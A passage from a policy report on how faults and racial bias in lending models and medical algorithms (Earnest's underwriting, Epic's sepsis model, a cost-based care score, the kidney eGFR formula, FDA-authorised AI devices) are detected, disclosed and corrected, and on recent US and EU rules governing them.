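Earnest corrected the faults before the public knew of them, so publicity cannot have caused the corrections. The investigation may have prompted Earnest to end the green-card rule, but the settlement does not state when the investigation began. Earnest stopped using the default rate nearly eight years before that use was disclosed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending, generally gives people five years to sue. Most applicants who were denied a loan because of their college's default rate would have run out of time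 to sue before they could learn the reason.

It is also unclear whether any of them got anything from the settlement. Earnest paid the $2.5 million to the state, and the attorney general may spend it on payments to consumers, other programmes or the state's general budget. The settlement does not give the number of people Earnest wrongly refused or overcharged, and does not require Earnest to reconsider their applications. In the Apple Card case, the report records higher limits for the two women whose complaints had spread on Twitter, but not whether the bank raised anyone else's limit after a fresh review.

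The Earnest settlement gives future applicants much stronger protection than Upstart's agreement. Earnest must test its models every year and keep a list of the models, their test results and the dates each was in use, which would let an investigator reconstruct most of the five dates. It had 180 days to review its compliance, 90 more to correct any problems and another 60 to report to the state, and it must then file three annual reports. If the attorney general believes that Earnest has broken the terms, she can go to court after giving it a chance to respond, which makes the settlement an example of what Fox calls hard accountability.

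But the reports go to the attorney general, and the settlement doesn't require their publication or limit how large a gap between groups may be. Earnest must comply with fair lending law, so it could still face the disagreement Upstart had with its monitor over how much accuracy to give up to narrow such a gap.

These two cases cannot show how quickly lenders usually correct their models, because regulators choose which cases to publish, and a famous complainant or a negotiated settlement makes publication more likely. The New York Department says its routine examinations in the previous year had led other lenders to correct faults such as excessive staff discretion. It doesn't name those lenders or give dates, so their corrections may have been faster or slower than the public ones.

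### Reasons for refusal

Lenders don't have to act on an audit finding unless a rule requires it. The most direct rule in American lending concerns the adverse action notice, which tells an applicant about a refusal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which sets out the Act's detailed requirements, entitle the applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal.

A lender can give a reason for refusing an application without explaining the decision, as Earnest's notices show. Staff who refused an application by hand chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some of the education variables that the model used, so staff picked another reason. Earnest later used a second model to generate the reasons. When the second model failed, an employee had to work out why the first had refused the application, without any insight into how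 it had reached its decision.

Giving an applicant the wrong reason for a refusal can be worse than giving her none. Suppose a lender refuses her because of her college but tells her that her income is too low. She may take a second job and reapply, with no reason to suspect that the lender is judging her by other people's defaults. The settlement therefore requires Earnest to be able to check the accuracy of each reason on every notice. It also calls for methods to ensure that Earnest uses interpretable models. Blattner and colleagues' results suggest that this could reduce accuracy if Earnest complied only by using very simple models.

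Even accurate notices would not have revealed the racial pattern. Someone has to compare the groups to find it, and the law has to attach some consequence to the result.

### Disparate impact after July 2026

From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" for credit, which is the basis of the three-step test for disparate impact. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removed the effects test, effective 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for it.

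Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that lenders still may not treat people differently because of a protected characteristic. They also may not design or apply a neutral criterion as a proxy for one with the intention of helping or harming a group. The state's case against Earnest's use of the default rate rested on the effects of that use, but a federal regulator applying the new text to the same facts would need evidence of Earnest's intent.

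The Bureau's main argument is about the wording of the credit law, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, reasoning that anti-discrimination laws cover such claims when their text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset of those who took them. The credit law has no comparable phrase about consequences. The Bureau concluded that matching the statute was "paramount" and outweighed any reliance on the old interpretation.

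The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, makes the opposing case in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. In 1971 the Supreme Court read similar words in employment law to cover unintended effects, and according to congressional reports on the credit law, lawmakers wanted the same approach. Congress later amended the Act several times without objecting to the effects test. The Center thinks it implausible that regulators under both parties misread the law for half a century.

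The change is part of a wider policy of removing disparate impact from federal rules and enforcement. President Trump set out that policy in an April 2025 executive order, which presents it as a way to protect equal opportunity and merit. Lenders can also reasonably complain that the old test was vague, as Upstart's dispute with its monitor showed.

But an intent test is poorly suited to machine learning, because a model can combine harmless variables into a stand-in for race without anyone intending it or even noticing. An effects test gives lenders a reason to look for such patterns, whereas an intent test may leave a lender that finds one worse off than a lender that never looked, since keeping the model after the discovery could serve as evidence of intent. The complaint about vagueness seems a better argument for setting a limit on the acceptable loss of accuracy than for abandoning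 the effects test.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. It argues that the rule contradicts the statute and that the Bureau allowed only 32 days for comments, answered them inadequately and did an inadequate cost-benefit analysis. The Bureau received more than 60,000 comments and adopted the rule almost unchanged. Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart, is among the Alliance's lawyers. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case.

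On 29 October the National Urban League and an association of community development groups sued in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Their lawyers come from the National Consumer Law Center and the Legal Defense Fund, which had negotiated the Upstart agreement, so neither organization is a neutral guide to the rule. If a court reaches the main question, it will have to interpret the Act for itself, because the Supreme Court has ended deference to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

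Other laws still limit unintended effects. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home. Protection for credit cards, car loans and personal loans depends on the state. The National Consumer Law Center lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among those with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. A national lender could therefore use one model in two states and face a claim in only one of them, so it may find it simpler to keep testing everywhere.

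The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact in their confidential examinations. According to *OCC Drops "Disparate Impact" Oversight*, they will not even request information about a bank's risk of it.

### The new guidance on bank models

Examiners can also ask whether a bank tests its models properly. From 2011 they used guidance the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced on 17 April 2026. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) compares the two versions.

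| Topic | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Most methods that turn data into quantitative estimates | Complex methods only, and not simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Which banks | No minimum size at first | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No set schedule |
| Board of directors | Approves the bank's policies and reviews them every year | No specific tasks |
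| Models bought from a vendor | The bank obtains evidence of how the vendor built them and validates them independently | The bank develops an understanding of them and monitors their results |
| Generative and agentic AI | Did not yet exist in banking | Excluded |

Most credit models predict repayment from an applicant's data and generate no text, so the exclusion of generative AI does not affect them, but it does affect a system that reads an applicant's documents and drafts a recommendation. OCC (2026) explained that the technology was novel and changing rapidly, and announced that the agencies would request information about it. In the same release, it withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models.

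The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements". A bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it, but examiners can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The 2011 version was not formally binding either, but it referred to "supervisory expectations", and banks could not be sure what would happen if they ignored it.

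The change has a reasonable defence, because a bank with a thousand models, many of them trivial, can put its validators to better use than reviewing every one each year. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article, argues that banks must still address the AI risks that the guidance leaves out. Under the old guidance, an examiner who found that a bank had not reviewed its credit model for three years could point to a missed expectation. Now the examiner has to link the neglect to a broken law or a danger to the bank. The examiner may establish that link late for an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses, because a model can turn away good borrowers for years without costing the bank enough to make it unsafe.

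### The OCC's framework for AI

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for examiners titled *Super Intelligence* (2026), a term it uses for AI in general, following a presidential order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes six topics that examiners may consider, from a system's purpose to the evidence that its controls work. The framework explicitly covers credit decisions.

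Much of the framework's content would help an auditor. A bank may record what each system is for, name an executive responsible for it, decide when a person must approve its output, and report incidents and customer remediation internally. The framework suggests closer control where a failure would do more harm or be harder to reverse. But nearly every suggestion is worded with "may", and the framework creates no new requirements or expectations for banks.

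Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework on 23 November. It objected that the framework does not deal with models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, and leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). It also said the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate kind of risk.

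The charge of inconsistency looks right. Examiners should not require a bank to define a separate risk appetite (the amount of risk it is willing to take) for AI, yet the framework suggests that boards may establish one. The criticism about boards is only partly fair, since the framework discusses their role but doesn't require them to do anything. The framework also acknowledges that AI can make an outcome harder to explain and that a bank's legal duties stay the same, so a bank must still give reasons when it refuses credit. The complaint about fair lending is the most serious, because the OCC's examiners have also stopped looking for disparate impact. Better Markets wants independent audits of lending models and an explanation for every adverse credit decision that involves AI.

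### Credit scores in European law

European law gives applicants a stronger right to an explanation. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender or other business relies heavily on it. An agency therefore cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions by arguing that its customer made the final choice.

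In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided on 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated check found that she was not creditworthy. The court held that the "meaningful information" she was entitled to under EU data protection law is an explanation, in a form she can understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula is not enough, but it may be sufficient to tell her how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment.

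Dun & Bradstreet had argued that parts of its method were trade secrets. The court did not give applicants an automatic right to see trade secrets, but it did not let companies simply withhold them. Even if the applicant never sees the disputed information, the company must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and can impose a decision.

The AI Act goes beyond individual explanations by classifying systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. It also separates duties that American rules often leave to a bank's discretion.

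| Duty | Who must do it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Document | The system's provider | Keep technical records that authorities can inspect, and build the system to log its operation |
| Oversee | The lender | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to supervise it |
| Correct | The provider | Immediately fix, withdraw or disable a system that it has reason to think breaks the rules |
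| Report | The provider | Tell the authorities about a serious incident, normally within 15 days of learning of it |

A lender that builds its own model is also the provider and has all four duties. A serious incident can include a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination laws. Lenders must also tell applicants that they are using a high-risk system.

The reporting deadline limits the time between detection and disclosure to the authorities, but not disclosure to the public. The Act does not set a number of days for completing a correction, and it gives wrongly refused applicants no right to compensation, so they would have to rely on other laws. Lawmakers postponed the duties for credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies need to demonstrate compliance were late. Even then, a model already in use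 will generally come under the duties only after a significant change to its design, so a lender that leaves an old model alone could stay outside them for longer than one that tries to improve it.

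## Medical diagnosis: studies of models in hospital use

A hospital keeps records on its patients whether or not a model flagged them, so researchers can compare the model's outputs with what happened to every patient, sometimes without the developer's help. This full comparison isn't possible for lending models, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### A score that measured illness by its cost

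Many American health systems use commercial models to choose which patients with complex needs receive extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examines one of the most widely used of these models. The model allocated care rather than diagnosing patients, but the study shows how a model can predict accurately and still be biased.

The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3% for the extra care. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

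The fault was in the model's label, the quantity it was trained to predict. The manufacturer wanted to find patients who needed care and used the next year's medical costs as a stand-in. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of them had insurance, but poverty, difficulty travelling, distrust and doctors' biases can still reduce the care a patient gets. A model that predicts costs correctly therefore ranks Black patients below equally ill white patients on average, even though this one did not use race.

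An auditor who checked the model against costs would have passed it. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how many places the fault had shifted from Black to white patients by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, which differed only in the label each was trained to predict.

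| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Doctors made the final decision on many patients but corrected little of the bias. Clinicians who saw a biased model's predictions in experiments behaved similarly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random from each band of scores, a difference that chance could explain. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

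The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after they had finished their analysis. The manufacturer repeated it on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a label that combined health with costs, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to put an improved label into a future version, but the paper gives no release date and mentions no outside body that could order the change. A hospital could stop using the score but could not change the label, which the manufacturer controlled.

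The evidence for the cause is unusually strong because the researchers could see the model's inputs, label and outputs, as well as the patients' later health. But the study was observational, so it cannot show that the patients who missed out would have become healthier in the programme. It also counted only illnesses that doctors recorded. If Black patients saw doctors less often and had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger.

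### Epic's sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released a model to warn of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert when the score passes a limit.

Researchers usually judge sepsis prediction models by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 for its model, but in June 2021 an outside validation found 0.63. Tech Brew's *Study* (2021) misread these figures as the percentage of sepsis cases the model identified. That percentage depends on the score a hospital chooses to trigger an alert.

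Results also varied between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first version produced values from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. One likely reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Its score could therefore rise because a doctor had already begun treatment, in which case the doctor would learn nothing new from it.

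Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To compare the systems, they set the threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

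| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the test, just after the switch to version 2 | November 2024 | August 2023 | August 2024 | October 2023 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

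The first version of Epic's sepsis model, running silently on the same patients, had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, and the second did better at every site. The second version's results were also in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had measured itself, which is an improvement on the company's record. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models, including the original sepsis model, had generally done worse in outside tests than in the company's own.

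The new version still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. The model also needs a blood count to make a reliable prediction in a patient's first hour, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of the total. However, an alert would have given the excluded patients little warning because they were already so ill.

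The comparison may slightly overstate the second version's performance. A patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and only the second version's alerts reached the staff. If an alert prompted a doctor to order both, a false alarm could count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch, so this effect was probably small. Their study cannot show whether the new version saved lives, because it did not compare deaths with and without the alerts.

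Epic released the revision about seventeen months after the 2021 validation. It addressed faults that outsiders had criticised, which suggests that the criticism influenced it, though Epic might have been planning an update anyway. Each organisation then decided whether to install the revision, test it or turn the alerts off. The University of Michigan, whose researchers led the 2021 validation, did not switch until two years after the release. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

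### Why a fair X-ray model may not stay fair

Models that read chest X-rays can unfairly underdiagnose some groups of patients, calling them healthy when they are sick. Earlier research found that such models underdiagnose Black patients more often than others. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023, journal version 2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues investigated why this happens and whether a correction at one hospital works at another.

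Researchers trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to detect three conditions or recognise a healthy chest. They used standard training for some models and, for others, methods meant to make a model fairer, such as giving more weight to groups for which it performs badly. Underdiagnosis rates differed by as much as 30 percentage points between age groups.

A second model could predict patients' age, sex and race from the diagnostic models' internal features, although nobody had trained the diagnostic models to detect these characteristics. The more these features revealed about a group, the larger the gap tended to be. This correlation suggests, but does not prove, that the diagnostic models used the characteristics as shortcuts.

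The corrections worked well on new X-rays from the same Boston collection. Standard models missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 80 to 100 and those aged 18 to 40. Some corrected models closed this gap with similar overall accuracy. In recognising healthy chests, however, models with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis had larger gaps in calibration, so the same score corresponded to different risks for different groups. Mathematical results predict this conflict between fairness measures.

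Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from other places. For 16 combinations of a task and a characteristic, they checked whether the models that were fairest in Boston were also fairest elsewhere.

| Relation between fairness in Boston and elsewhere | Combinations |
|---|---|
| The fairer models in Boston were clearly fairer elsewhere | 8 |
| Only a weak relation | 3 |
| The fairer models in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere | 5 |

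Accuracy carried over much more reliably than fairness, so a hospital that tests only a new model's accuracy could miss a gap between groups. For example, a model trained at Stanford to recognise healthy chests had no significant gap between men and women there. On the Boston X-rays, it wrongly called sick women healthy 3.9 percentage points more often than at Stanford, and sick men 0.8 points more often.

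A simplified example shows how a correction can fail in this way. Suppose a hospital finds that a model gives sick women scores 5 points lower than equally sick men, and adds 5 points to every woman's score. Both sexes now have the same chance of a missed diagnosis. At a second hospital, with different scanners and patients, the original model gives equally sick women and men the same scores. If that hospital installs the corrected version, the extra 5 points lead to more missed diagnoses among men than women, and more false alarms among women than men. Only a test on the second hospital's data would reveal the problem.

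In the X-ray study, the models whose features contained the least information about patients' characteristics were often the fairest at new hospitals. Developers can use this measure to choose a model before release. It is a better guide than a small fairness gap at the original hospital, but the pattern does not always hold, so it does not replace testing the model at the hospital where it will be used.

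Large vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, require more local testing. A clinician can ask one model about many conditions, and fairness in the X-ray study varied with both the condition and the group. A hospital that finds no gap between groups for fluid around the lungs cannot assume there is none for a collapsed lung.

Many hospitals have too few patients to test reliably whether a model works equally well across groups. Wong and colleagues checked the sepsis model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. But the Oregon site had only 53 Black patients with sepsis in about 17 months. Detecting a six-point gap there, as in the earlier sample-size example, would require at least 540 such patients, or about 15 years of data. Hospitals can pool their data, but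 a pooled result may hide a gap that exists at only one of them.

The X-ray study also has limits. The labels in most large X-ray collections come from radiologists' reports, so if radiologists miss a disease more often in one group, a model that misses the same cases is scored as correct. The study used research models on stored images and did not follow patients to see whether missed findings delayed their treatment.

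For the same reason, most of the five dates do not apply. The researchers had detected and disclosed the transfer problem by December 2023, but no product was in use that could be corrected, and no body was required to order a correction. A hospital that buys an X-ray model can refuse to use it until it passes a local test, though Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without local testing.

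### The kidney formula, a correction with a deadline

The American transplant system corrected a racial bias under an order that set a deadline and compensated patients. The fault was in a fixed formula rather than a learned model, so it was much easier to find and replace. But the order shows what a body with authority over every hospital in its field can require.

Laboratories use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), a 1999 change to the formula adjusted Black patients' results, which could raise their estimates by as much as 16%. The change was based on studies with few Black patients and on a false theory about creatinine.

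Patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20 or below. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient have the same test results, which give an estimate of 18 without the adjustment. The white patient qualifies, but the adjustment could raise the Black patient's estimate to as high as 20.9, and that patient would then have to wait until the disease gets worse.

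The adjustment was public, and some laboratory reports even gave one value for Black patients and another for everyone else. Doctors still used it for more than twenty years, which is strong evidence that openness alone does not correct a fault. But people could see the adjustment without knowing that it did harm. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (2021), Zelnick, Leca and colleagues studied 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease. The usual estimates did not match directly measured kidney function well, and patients reached the threshold sooner without the adjustment.

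Two kidney organisations had set up a task force on the question in 2020, and it recommended a formula without race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned race-based formulas for its purposes from 27 July 2022. The ban did nothing for people already on the list, so on 5 December 2022 the OPTN's board approved a second order. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2022) gave every kidney transplant programme until 3 January 2024 to do the following:

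1. Tell all its registered patients about the review.
2. Find each Black patient who would have qualified earlier without the adjustment.
3. Apply for the missing waiting time on that patient's behalf.
4. Tell patients whether they were eligible.
5. Sign a statement that it had finished.

The OPTN would refer any programme that failed to comply to its professional standards committee, which could decide what action to take.

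Howell (2024) reports in *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* that all 230 active programmes had signed by 4 January 2024. By then 13,528 patients had received credit for extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years and a maximum of 21 years. The usual wait for a kidney is three to five years, so 1.7 years is a large gain.

A later study covered 181,314 transplant candidates between January 2022 and June 2025. HealthDay (2026) reports that the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, while the rate for everyone else did not change significantly. Both rates then declined gradually at the same pace, so the policy's effect appears to have been a one-time increase.

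The policy may not have caused the whole increase, because something else that helped Black candidates could have changed at about the same time. The results also do not show how many people received a transplant because of it. Of the 21,119 candidates who got extra time by June 2025, 7,484 received a kidney during the study, but many of them would have eventually received one without the credit.

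The signed statements were also weaker evidence than they appeared. Fewer than one in three Black candidates got any extra time. Some had no claim, for example because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed. Others may have received no extra time because nobody could find their old test results. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes a transplant centre that identified 274 Black patients for a possible adjustment. Only 109 received one, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records and nine had died.

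The OPTN's standards committee later asked for clearer instructions, and *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) explains the resulting rules. Since 10 September 2025, each programme has needed a written procedure listing the records its staff will search, and must note the outcome in the patient's file. It must also tell patients whether it applied for extra time and whether the OPTN granted it. Programmes had until 11 September 2026 to send the new notices to people who had joined the list since January 2024. A patient who knows that a search found nothing can look for the missing test result, so the added transparency made the redress easier to claim.

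The order covered only patients on the waiting list, so even a perfect search would have missed harmed patients who had died before the order took effect or whose doctors had never referred them for a transplant.

### How long the corrections took

| | Care-management score | Epic's sepsis model | Kidney formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | In use by 2013 | 2018 | 1999 |
| Detected | By March 2019 | By June 2021 | By 2019 |
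| Disclosed | October 2019 | June 2021 | The adjustment was public throughout |
| Corrected | Trial version by October 2019, with no release date in the study | New version in November 2022, which many hospitals had not adopted by August 2025 | July 2022 for new estimates, and January 2024 as the deadline for waiting times |
| Confirmed as corrected | Trial version only | February 2026, at four health systems | March 2026 |
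| Who could order a change | The manufacturer | Epic for the model, each health system for its use | The OPTN, for every kidney transplant programme |

The kidney formula took by far the longest to correct, so a powerful regulator does not guarantee speed. The OPTN's power did help once it decided to act. It reached every programme within thirteen months of its board's vote, whereas more than 100 organisations still used Epic's old sepsis model nearly three years after Epic released the new one. Part of the difference is that a hospital can change a formula in its software far more easily than it can install, tune and test a new model.

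Redress was also easier to arrange for kidney patients, because a transplant programme can recalculate an old test result and credit the patient with the lost years of waiting time. Hospitals have no comparable remedy for patients whose sepsis they treated too late.

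## Medical diagnosis: what device records show about disclosure and recalls

Individual hospital studies cannot show how common faults are, because researchers choose which models to examine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, so researchers can survey the whole market. They can read a public summary of the evidence for most devices, and search separate databases for recalls and reports of malfunctions and injuries. These records cover many more models than the hospital studies but give much less detail about each.

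Most AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that 877 of 903 devices had taken this route. The route does not require the maker to test the device on patients, and the older product need not use AI.

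### What the public summaries contain

Researchers scored 1,012 summaries, covering devices authorised up to December 2024, for transparency across 17 categories of information about the model's development and performance. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. In 2021 the FDA issued principles of good machine learning practice, which encourage makers to use representative data and to test performance in subgroups. Scores were 0.88 points higher after that (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23). The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the principles may not have caused it. Even the newer summaries lacked more than 12 of the 17 categories on average.

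Windecker and colleagues recorded what a hospital could learn from the files about clinical testing.

| Information in the public files | Devices, out of 903 |
|---|---|
| A clinical performance study | 505 (56%) |
| A statement that the maker did no such study | 218 (24%) |
| No indication either way | 180 (20%) |
| The share of true cases the device detects | 183 (20%) |
| Data on men and women separately | 145 (16%) |
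| Data on separate age groups | 117 (13%) |

Information on race is even scarcer. In a review of 691 devices authorised by July 2023, only 31 summaries described the demographics of the patients in the tests, and 17 included an assessment of bias by race or ethnicity. Some assessment of bias appeared for 2.5% of devices authorised before 2021 and 19% of those authorised later.

Few makers have tested whether their devices improve patients' health. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026). They found registered trials for 34 devices. For three of these, the main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy.

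The true number is probably higher than three. The researchers found registered trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they would have missed any trial without a link. Working from a shorter list of devices, Windecker and colleagues had already counted 53 with prospective studies, which collect new data instead of using old records. Those studies may not have measured patients' health either, but the difference suggests that the later search was incomplete. Some devices don't need an outcome trial. A hospital can reasonably judge software that sharpens a scan by the quality of the image, but it needs stronger evidence for a model used to decide which patients a doctor sees first.

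The FDA's reviewers see much more than the public does. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, point out that only part of the confidential material device makers submit reaches the public summary. A summary with no results by race therefore doesn't prove that the reviewers ignored race. As in a confidential bank examination, the maker answers to a regulator, and outsiders have to trust the regulator's judgement.

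Lui and Wang doubt that longer summaries would be enough. A hospital might learn that a device misses more disease in women without learning who has to act on the gap or how a patient could seek a remedy. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test and did not code the summaries themselves.

### How a recall works

A typical recall of a medical device has five steps:

1. The maker learns of a fault from its own tests, a hospital or a patient.
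2. It chooses a correction, such as a software update, a new warning or the removal of the product, and notifies its customers.
3. It informs the FDA, which classifies the recall by the danger to patients. Class I is the most serious.
4. The maker carries out the correction and checks that customers have acted on it.
5. The FDA reviews the work and terminates the recall, which closes the file.

The FDA can order a recall when a device may cause serious injury or death, but most recalls begin only after the maker decides that something is wrong. The trade magazine 24x7, reporting on a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), writes that the FDA has limited authority over how makers carry out the recalls they start.

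### Why two studies counted different numbers of recalls

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 devices to 182 recall events. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted 43 recalled devices using Windecker and colleagues' data.

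| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| End of the recall data | November 2024 | 31 August 2024 |
| Recalled devices | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| What counts as a recall | Each pairing of a recall number with a device | One recall per device |
| Total recalls | 182 | 43 |
| Timing | 43% of recalls within a year of authorisation | Median of 458 days from authorisation to recall |

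Most of the difference between 182 and 43 comes from what the two studies count. If a maker issues two recall numbers for one software fault, and each covers the same three scanners, Lee and colleagues count six events, while Ren and colleagues count three recalled devices.

The difference between 60 and 43 devices is harder to explain. Lee and colleagues had a slightly longer list of devices and almost three more months of recalls, and the teams may also have matched devices to recalls differently. Ren and colleagues cite the earlier study but do not explain why the two figures differ.

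The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. Lee and colleagues estimate that makers recall 3.4% of AI devices within a year of authorisation and 8.2% within five years. Recalls also look earlier in both studies than they will prove to be, because so many of the devices are new. Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, found that 39% of 1,016 authorised devices had received their authorisation since January 2023. By late 2024, a device authorised in 2023 could have been recalled early but not late.

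### Whether poor disclosure predicts a recall

Ren and colleagues estimate that devices with missing information about clinical studies had a 39% higher hazard of recall than otherwise similar devices with a reported study (hazard ratio 1.39). The hazard is the chance of a recall at a given moment for a device that has not yet had one.

Under the researchers' model, there is a 95% probability that the true hazard ratio lies between 0.84 and 3.52 (the 95% credible interval). Missing information could therefore be associated with a hazard anywhere from 16% lower to about 3.5 times as high.

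Ren and colleagues still call this an association because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1 (or below 1, for a protective effect). In a simple model with no prior assumptions, a characteristic with no effect would meet that standard in one direction or the other about 40% of the time. Their method pulls weak effects towards zero, which should reduce such false associations, but they examined more than 30 characteristics, and some could still have passed by chance.

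The raw recall rates point to a different explanation.

| What the public files contain | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| A clinical study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| A statement that there was no study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
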